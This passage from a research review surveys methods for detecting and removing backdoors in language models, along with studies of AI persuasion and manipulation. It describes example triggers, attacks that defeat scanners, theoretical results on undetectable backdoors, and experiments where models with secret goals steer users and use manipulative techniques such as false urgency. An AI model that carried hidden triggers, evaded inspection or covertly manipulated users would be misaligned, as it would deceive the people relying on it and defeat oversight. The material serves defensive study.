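Comparing word probabilities worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors, and it needs only the models' outputs. But it failed when the researchers trained the suspect model to behave like its base model whenever the trigger was absent. The weight comparison still worked on those models, but it missed backdoors disguised in other ways, which did not affect the output comparison. No single method worked against both kinds of disguise.

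The study also included controls that earlier comparisons of this kind lacked. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two findings that seemed to reveal backdoors also appeared in these harmless models. For instance, a method that searched for triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in a control, because that model had also learned to recognise the phrase. An inspector who finds an unusual phrase therefore has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

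### Finding a trigger without running the suspect

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights alone. This method doesn't run the suspect model, so the model cannot misbehave during the inspection.

If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this word more than others. The method measures that effect for every token k in the vocabulary and calls it σ(k), which is unrelated to the σ in ToxScreen. The raw number is almost useless, because all fine-tuned versions of the same base tend to change in similar ways. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares the suspect with several clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

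z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) is the average effect on that token in comparisons between clean models, and s(k) is how much that effect normally varies. A high z means the suspect model's change on this token was unusually large. The method reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

In Khilar's example, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. Without being given the phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then try phrases containing that word.

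Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The procedure ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. However, both models had well under a billion weights and performed one artificial task. The method also needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which a recipient may not have, and it can't report a trigger made only of digits.

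The method also failed against attackers who knew how it worked. One attack hid the trigger in all 16 models tested. In another, the attacker trained the model to lower the score, which defeated the method in both backdoor designs that Khilar tried. After that training, the backdoor still worked every time and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

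Haselhorst and colleagues don't require the exact base model. Their method starts with any suitable public model that the inspector trusts:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity.
2. Fine-tune the trusted model until its activity on those prompts closely matches the suspect's.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their activity still differs.
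4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It can't learn a backdoor that the training prompts never activated, so the two models should differ most on prompts that are close to the trigger. For a prompt x, one version of the score adds up the differences across all layers:

s(x) = Σ ‖h(trusted, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

where h is the list of numbers that a layer produces.

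In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and those expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. The top results would have given a reader a good clue to both parts of the trigger.

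The method also gave strong signals for several backdoors that other researchers had built. It gave a modest signal for political censorship in Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in a DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that even a clear difference couldn't show whether anyone had introduced the censorship deliberately.

This approach is promising for triggers with a meaning, which Microsoft's scanner handles badly. It is weak on random strings, because they have no related prompts that would lead an inspector towards them. The test was also easier than a real inspection, because the researchers had deliberately included some prompt groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights.

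Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to that of a clean one. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% or less, which suggests that evading the scanner weakens the backdoor. But they tested only this backdoor, and the result may not hold for others. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues with a similar constraint, backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed, but those that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training had ruined. Hughes and colleagues did not run Haselhorst's scanner on these models, so it might still have caught them.

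### Probes that read internal activity

A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues describe a version for language models:

1. Run the model on prompts with the trigger and prompts without it.
2. At one layer, record the list of numbers at the end of each prompt.
3. Average the lists for prompts that activated the backdoor, average the rest, and subtract one average from the other. The result, d, is the direction that separates the two groups.
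4. For a new prompt with activity h, calculate the score d · h. If it is above a chosen threshold, treat the backdoor as active.

Researchers tested probes on the backdoors in 40 language models. The median AUC was 0.993, and most probes performed best by about the fourth of the models' 32 layers. To check that a probe wasn't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers added that word to the clean prompts too, and the results hardly changed. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's response came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come at any later point.

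These probes, and the features that Antoun and colleagues used to identify triggered prompts, needed examples of the trigger, which a recipient doesn't have. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a probe built from general pairs of contrasting prompts could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such a probe doesn't need examples of the trigger, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the inspector still needs some idea of what the bad behaviour would be.

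A probe also responds only when the trigger is present, so it will miss a backdoor if the inspector's test prompts don't include the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to confirming beforehand that it has no backdoor.

### Scanning from answers alone

Inspectors without the weights have fewer options. One is BAIT, a scanner that did very well in TrojAI, which looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response and follows the most likely continuations across a range of harmless prompts. Backdoor training tends to make each word of a fixed response strongly predict the next, so the response may appear as a series of nearly certain words. BAIT needs the model's probabilities as well as its text, and some hosted services don't provide the probabilities.

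BAIT is much less suitable when the harmful response has no fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT flagged every clean code-writing model in its test. Adding a check for vulnerable code eliminated these false alarms, but the combined scanner found only 30% of the poisoned models on average.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) looked for backdoors using only the text of a model's answers. They gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used its answer as the next prompt, and repeated this up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually contain a trigger.

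With 20 starting prompts per model, the loop exposed five of six backdoored models, which had between 3 and 15 billion weights. It worked for 23 of the 120 pairs of model and prompt, or 19%, while repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one. The loop also raised two false alarms on clean models. The chance of success clearly wasn't the same for every model, since no prompt exposed the sixth. If every prompt had an independent 19% chance of success, 20 prompts would expose about 99% of models (1 − 0.81²⁰).

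The backdoors were also unusually easy to reach. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were backdoor examples, and most of those concerned stolen passwords or keys. A model trained mainly on such material would tend to produce more of it, and one of the starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The harmful replies were fixed labels that a program could recognise, whereas a real attacker would probably use a much smaller share of poisoned data and a less obvious response. The loop takes few enough resources to be practical to try, but this experiment provides little evidence of how often it would expose a carefully hidden backdoor.

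Other scanners that work from a model's answers have also done worse outside their developers' tests. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's developers measured an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. On three groups of models poisoned by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors. Another scanner, ICLScan, teaches the model a harmless practice backdoor within the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Its developers reported nearly perfect results, but it found none of the backdoors in one of the Microsoft groups and two thirds in the group where it did best, even though the testers gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did.

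### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoored models are rare. Suppose 5 of 226,310 files are bad, the figures from the Malspark scan of Hugging Face for malicious chat templates. A scanner that catches 90% of bad files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 2,263 clean files and four or five bad ones.

| | Files | Expected flags |
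|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 4.5 |
| Clean | 226,305 | 2,263 |
| Total | 226,310 | about 2,268 |

Only 4.5 of about 2,268 flags would be right, or roughly one in 500. For half of the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000 clean files.

These figures cover only templates. The rate of backdoored weights is unknown and could be lower than in the example or much higher, so nobody can calculate what share of a scanner's alarms on a public site would be correct.

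The published tests are also far too small to establish a very low false alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing that test. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below one in 50,000 would require testing about 150,000 clean models without a false alarm.

False alarms are easier to deal with if the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, because the inspector can insert it into new prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. If the scanner gives only a probability, the inspector has to investigate more than 2,000 models by other means.

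A scan is more informative when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose an inspector thinks a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, perhaps because an anonymous account uploaded it under a misleading name. With the same scanner, a flag raises that chance to about 91%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1%. But the 1% figure holds only if the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors this attacker might have used. If the trigger were a topic and the scanner could find only fixed phrases, a clean result would leave the chance close to 10%.

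## Can a model be proved clean, or cleaned?

No current test or scan can prove that a language model has no backdoor. Researchers can remove many of the backdoors they plant themselves, often with little loss of the model's ability, but a recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the removal worked.

### Why passing tests is not proof

Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long, but even prompts of 20 tokens, about one sentence, are too numerous to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁴. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, that would still leave 10²⁰ prompts. A tester who ran a billion would cover one in 100 billion, and running them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

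Testers therefore sample prompts, which works well for finding common faults. If a model passes n randomly chosen test prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of such prompts. After 10,000 passes, the limit is 0.03%. That would be an excellent result for accuracy, but it does little to rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a far rarer trigger and supply it at will.

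A backdoor often responds to part of its trigger, so counting exact prompts somewhat overstates the tester's difficulty, though the tester still has to get close to the trigger by luck. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained a Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a made-up eight-letter word. The model complied with 70% of 50 requests when given the whole word, and with 32% when given only its last three letters. In a Qwen model with the same trigger, the rates were 50% and 6%.

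### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, no inspector can detect a backdoor better than random tests can, provided that certain widely used assumptions in cryptography hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

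"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. It means that for every efficient test T,

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honestly trained model)| ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The formula means that any such test flags clean models practically as often as backdoored ones. An inspector with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

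The paper has separate results for an inspector who can only query the model and one who can read its weights.

| | Inspector who only queries | Inspector who reads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | The model's answers to any chosen inputs | The model's design, weights and training data |
| What the inspector cannot do | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
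| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple designs, one of them a network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a pattern hidden in random data, have no efficient solution |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of modern security depends on the one about signatures. An efficient method for finding the backdoors would also break the cryptography they rely on.

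People who download a model have its weights, so the right-hand column matters more to them. It covers far fewer models, but its guarantee is very strong. The attacker can use the customer's own data and training program and control only the random numbers used in training, so publishing the data and code would not expose the backdoor.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about a model's robustness. An attacker could supply a classifier that looks exactly like a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to fool it.

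Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor:

- The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program. This would cost the company much more than ordinary training, and it helps only a customer who already knows what program to ask for.
- The customer could add random noise to every input to drown out the attacker's small alteration. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger alteration.
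- The customer could train the model further. The backdoors in the query-only result can survive this, and the paper leaves open whether the others can.

### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender doesn't have to judge the whole model in advance, only to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. The paper sets this up as a game with functions that answer yes or no:

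1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

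Both functions must belong to a known class F. The main theorem gives the highest probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function to match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Θ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. Suppose we ignore that factor and the dimension is 1,000. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender loses about one game in 1,000. If it changes one answer in 500, the defender can do no better than guess at random.

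This limit comes from the defender's method in the proof. The defender uses the function's answers on a random sample of inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the actual answer differs from the prediction, the defender raises the alarm. Each sample has to be large compared with VC(F) for the prediction to be good, but small compared with 1/ε, or it will probably include other answers that the attacker changed. Both are possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). A rarer trigger therefore makes the defender's job easier in this game, although it is harder to find by testing.

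The defence also depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

Limits on computing time make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples, and for some others. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But, again under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute.

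Neither paper shows whether the backdoors in today's language models are detectable. The weights-reading result covers specially designed backdoors in much simpler models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned training data would probably leave detectable traces. The defender's theorem covers yes-or-no functions. A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the theorem would guarantee success only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and only with unlimited computing time. A real attacker can also choose the trigger. Under their assumptions, the results do rule out an efficient inspection program that works on every possible model.

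A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others that proves this is possible for some narrow classes of mathematical functions. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

A removal method has to disable the backdoor without ruining the model. The TrojAI programme combined both aims in a score called *fidelity*:

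fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × U₁/U₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and U₀ and U₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. If a treatment cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and the ordinary-task score from 60 to 57, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The simplest treatments are further training on good examples and *pruning*, which sets some of the model's weights to zero. Li and colleagues compared both with their own method, which prunes more selectively. Each model they tested had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The table shows average attack success across four ways of planting the backdoor.

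| Model | Untreated | Ordinary pruning | Fine-tuning for safety | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 82% | 21% | 54% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81% | 37% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30% | 26% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68% | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65% | 33% | 3% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning worked well on Gemma and Qwen, but more than half of the attacks still worked on the Llama models. A recipient couldn't have predicted this difference from the method alone. Ordinary pruning left substantial attack success rates on all the models and noticeably reduced the abilities of the Llama and Qwen models.

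The selective method first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when the string is present, about 0.1% of the total, and greatly reduces their weights. On average, the treated models kept about 97% of their ability in conversation, coding and following instructions, but this ability collapsed when the weights were reduced too far. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, attack success fell from 57% to 7%.

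The search found strings that were mostly garbled text unrelated to the real triggers, yet worked almost as well. They may have been general jailbreaks, like the strings that gradient searches found in the ToxScreen study. That would not matter much for this backdoor, since blocking the route from a harmful request to a harmful answer also disables the real trigger. But the search is designed for backdoors that defeat the model's refusals, so it would not look for a trigger that made the model write insecure code in answer to an innocent request.

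TrojAI tested pruning on networks that classify street signs. After pruning, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, and accuracy fell to 71% in backdoored networks and 51% in clean ones. Pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. Pruning can therefore badly damage a clean model. A method that corrects a network's internal activity while it runs reached a fidelity of 0.97, but its developers had trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored. Few recipients could assemble such a collection for a large language model.

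### Removing a dummy backdoor

Two studies from June 2026 explore whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by removing one with a known trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that different triggers can have similar effects inside a model. The researchers recorded how each trigger changed the model's internal activity, averaged the change over 50 prompts, and compared the directions of the changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, two triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. All of these triggers were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

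The defender plants a dummy backdoor with the same purpose, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the dummy trigger is present. The two steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how this affected unknown backdoors in models that were already trained. The last column is the average usefulness score, out of ten, that GPT-4o assigned.

| Model | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Usefulness |
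|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | 4.6 → 4.1 |

Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness, but Mistral's score fell by about 11%. Each success rate comes from one run with 99 requests.

The dummy seems to matter. On the Llama model, training on refusals without it left attack success at 58%, 88% and 24% for the three kinds of trigger. Quantizing the model to four bits hardly helped, with rates of 83%, 88% and 69%, so people who run compressed copies shouldn't expect that to remove a backdoor. Pruning did little either, but the researchers pruned only the small set of weights added in fine-tuning, so this was a weaker test than Li's. Another published defence, BEEAR, cut the random-string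 attack to 8% but reduced usefulness from 5.3 to 1.6. That result has a fidelity of only 0.27 by TrojAI's formula.

The method largely failed when the defender guessed the attacker's purpose wrong. In one test, the dummy trigger made the model begin its answers with an insult, while the unknown trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy backdoor cut the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and had no effect in Mistral. The dummy's own success rate fell from about 100% to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who checked only the dummy would have thought the treatment had worked.

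Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes carries over to others with different purposes. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion weights. Each had up to eight backdoors, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or small letters, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others.

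In the Llama model with eight billion weights, the French trigger worked nearly every time at first. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed it, while removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress it. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their success rates stayed close to 100% on average when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. The removals barely changed the model's score on a standard knowledge test, which was 62.6% before and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

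Removing one backdoor worked best against another when both needed similar changes inside the model. Removal also worked on backdoors planted at different stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers in pre-training, removing either one also removed the other.

This is encouraging for defenders who don't know the attacker's purpose, but all eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words. The models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

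Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, go further and say that defenders don't need to know the backdoor's trigger or purpose. Their method trains the model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. They report about 1% attack success afterwards and about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. These results are hard to reconcile with the failures Iwahana and colleagues saw across different purposes, so the method needs testing on the same models and backdoors. BackFlush also checks for a backdoor before treatment, and that check requires a clean model for comparison.

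### Whether anyone can confirm a removal

In all these experiments, the researchers measured success by giving the treated model the real trigger, which a recipient can't do. Ordinary tests would show whether the treated model still works, but not whether the backdoor is gone, because the model would have passed them before treatment too. In *Sleeper Agents*, some adversarial training made models look safer while their real triggers still worked. Similarly, Hirundo could check its modified Qwen model only for behaviours it already knew about.

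An attacker may also anticipate attempts to remove a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against attackers who knew about it. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor that works differently from the ones defenders are likely to plant and remove.

TrojAI's final conclusion is that complete backdoor removal is still an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that treatments can reduce the threat, but that none can guarantee a clean model or remove a backdoor precisely without risking damage to normal performance. They consider some methods promising, including SEAM, which trains a model on random labels until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct examples. This is practical for a classifier with one task, but a general language model has far more to relearn.

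### Cleaning a model or discarding it

Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. Assume that a dummy backdoor removes 95% of unknown ones if the recipient guesses the attacker's purpose, and none otherwise, and that the recipient has an even chance of guessing correctly. The remaining risk is

10% × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

The treatment has only halved the risk. A replacement would be safer if its chance of having a backdoor were below 5%, which seems easy to achieve with a model obtained directly from an established developer. Replacing the model also removes any hidden objective that the stranger trained in, whereas these removal experiments dealt only with triggers.

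If the suspect model is a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known one, the recipient can often download the original from its developer and fine-tune it on their own data. This lowers the risk because the recipient no longer relies on the stranger's model, but it doesn't prove that the new model is clean, since the original could have a backdoor too.

Cleaning makes more sense when no comparable model exists or when replacement is slow, as DoorDash expected it to be for one of its Chinese models. The company could then clean the model, check that it still performs its task, and keep looking for a replacement.

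## Can the conversation itself do harm?

If a recipient has rebuilt the model's file, connected no tools and taken the computer offline, the model can affect the world only through the person who reads its replies. Those replies could still misinform that person or persuade them to make a bad decision. A hidden objective, such as a bias towards one supplier, would work this way.

### Persuasion and manipulation

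*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what somebody believes or does. *Rational persuasion* offers facts and reasons, is open about its goal and leaves people to judge for themselves. *Manipulation* bypasses their judgement, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a common bias. A model promoting a loan could persuade rationally by comparing interest rates honestly, or manipulate by falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight. The Google DeepMind researchers measure the method and the result separately, because manipulation sometimes leads to a good decision and rational persuasion to a bad one. Since rational persuasion requires an open goal, a model with a hidden objective would arguably be manipulating its users even if everything it told them was true.

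Their experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of steering them towards one option. Others read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave another version the same secret goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of these techniques, compared with 8.8% from the other. A model with a secret goal can therefore use manipulative techniques even if nobody tells it to.

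More manipulation didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. On supplements, the version with only the secret goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of mind and attacks on other groups with more, but these correlations don't establish cause. A recipient who searches a model's replies for manipulative phrases would therefore learn little about how much the model influences people.

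### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them, and rated it again. Agreement typically rose 9.4 points more than in a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

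The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the models' claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product,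 because telling a Llama model to invent information produced more errors without making it more persuasive.

The experiment also tested whether a small downloadable model could become a strong persuader. A second model predicted which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and the user saw only that one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with eight billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so a downloaded file would not include it. Fine-tuning the Llama models' own weights on 9,270 successful conversations made no significant difference. An attacker might do better by training the weights with the second model's scores, which the researchers did not try.

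*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had trained to persuade and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much opinions changed, in points out of 100, relative to a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
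| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

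Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again between five and ten months later. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect when participants made a new decision about giving four and a half months later. This fading is less reassuring when the first decision can't be undone, as when someone transfers their savings on a model's advice and can't recover them.

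### What weeks of conversation add

Over a longer period, a model can learn about the user, gain their trust and try repeatedly to persuade them. The evidence on whether this makes it more persuasive is mixed.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, tested whether personal information makes a debater more persuasive. They had 820 people hold short written debates with either another person or GPT-4, which argued whichever side the researchers gave it. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it, though the true increase could be anywhere from 26% to 161%. For example, if half of the participants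 moved towards the human's side, an 81.7% increase in the odds would mean that about 65% moved towards GPT-4's. Without the personal information, the odds were about 21% higher with GPT-4 than with a person, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model had participants' own explanations of their views. Its result is probably the better guide to what a short profile adds. Neither study shows what a model could do with weeks of private conversation.

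People seem to warm to a chatbot over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, from one session to the next. They also volunteered more personal information, although the study can't show that the closeness caused this.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested familiarity and repetition together, in conditions close to those of a model with a hidden political objective. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks it behaved normally, and users' trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject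 fitted the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, this is equivalent to a 1 percentage point change in support from the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and a 21 point change from the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

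The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. If the hidden instruction affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a few passing remarks were also much weaker than a sustained argument. A model could raise its subject more often, but people would notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed quickly.

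A model's slant has much more effect on subjects that people already want to discuss. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk about social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Shopping gives a model an even better chance to persuade, because the user is asking for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose one of five books. When the AI promoted a sponsored book, 61% chose it, compared with 41% when the promotion was subtle and 22% in the weakest comparison group. Random choice would have given 20%. Hidden commercial bias is therefore a more realistic worry than a hidden political campaign, at least for a model that people mostly ask for practical help.

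Warnings can reduce the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a short general warning gave participants some protection when they read it before a model tried to change their views.

### Effects that nobody asked the model to produce

In every experiment above that measured changes in opinions or purchases, researchers had told the models to persuade people. A model can also influence people without being told to.

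*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, on whether daily conversations with AI change whom people prefer to talk to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) gives the results for 981 people who talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day. Preference for talking to humans fell by 10.3% and preference for talking to AI rose by 11.6% among those who discussed personal matters. Neither preference changed noticeably among those who kept to impersonal subjects.

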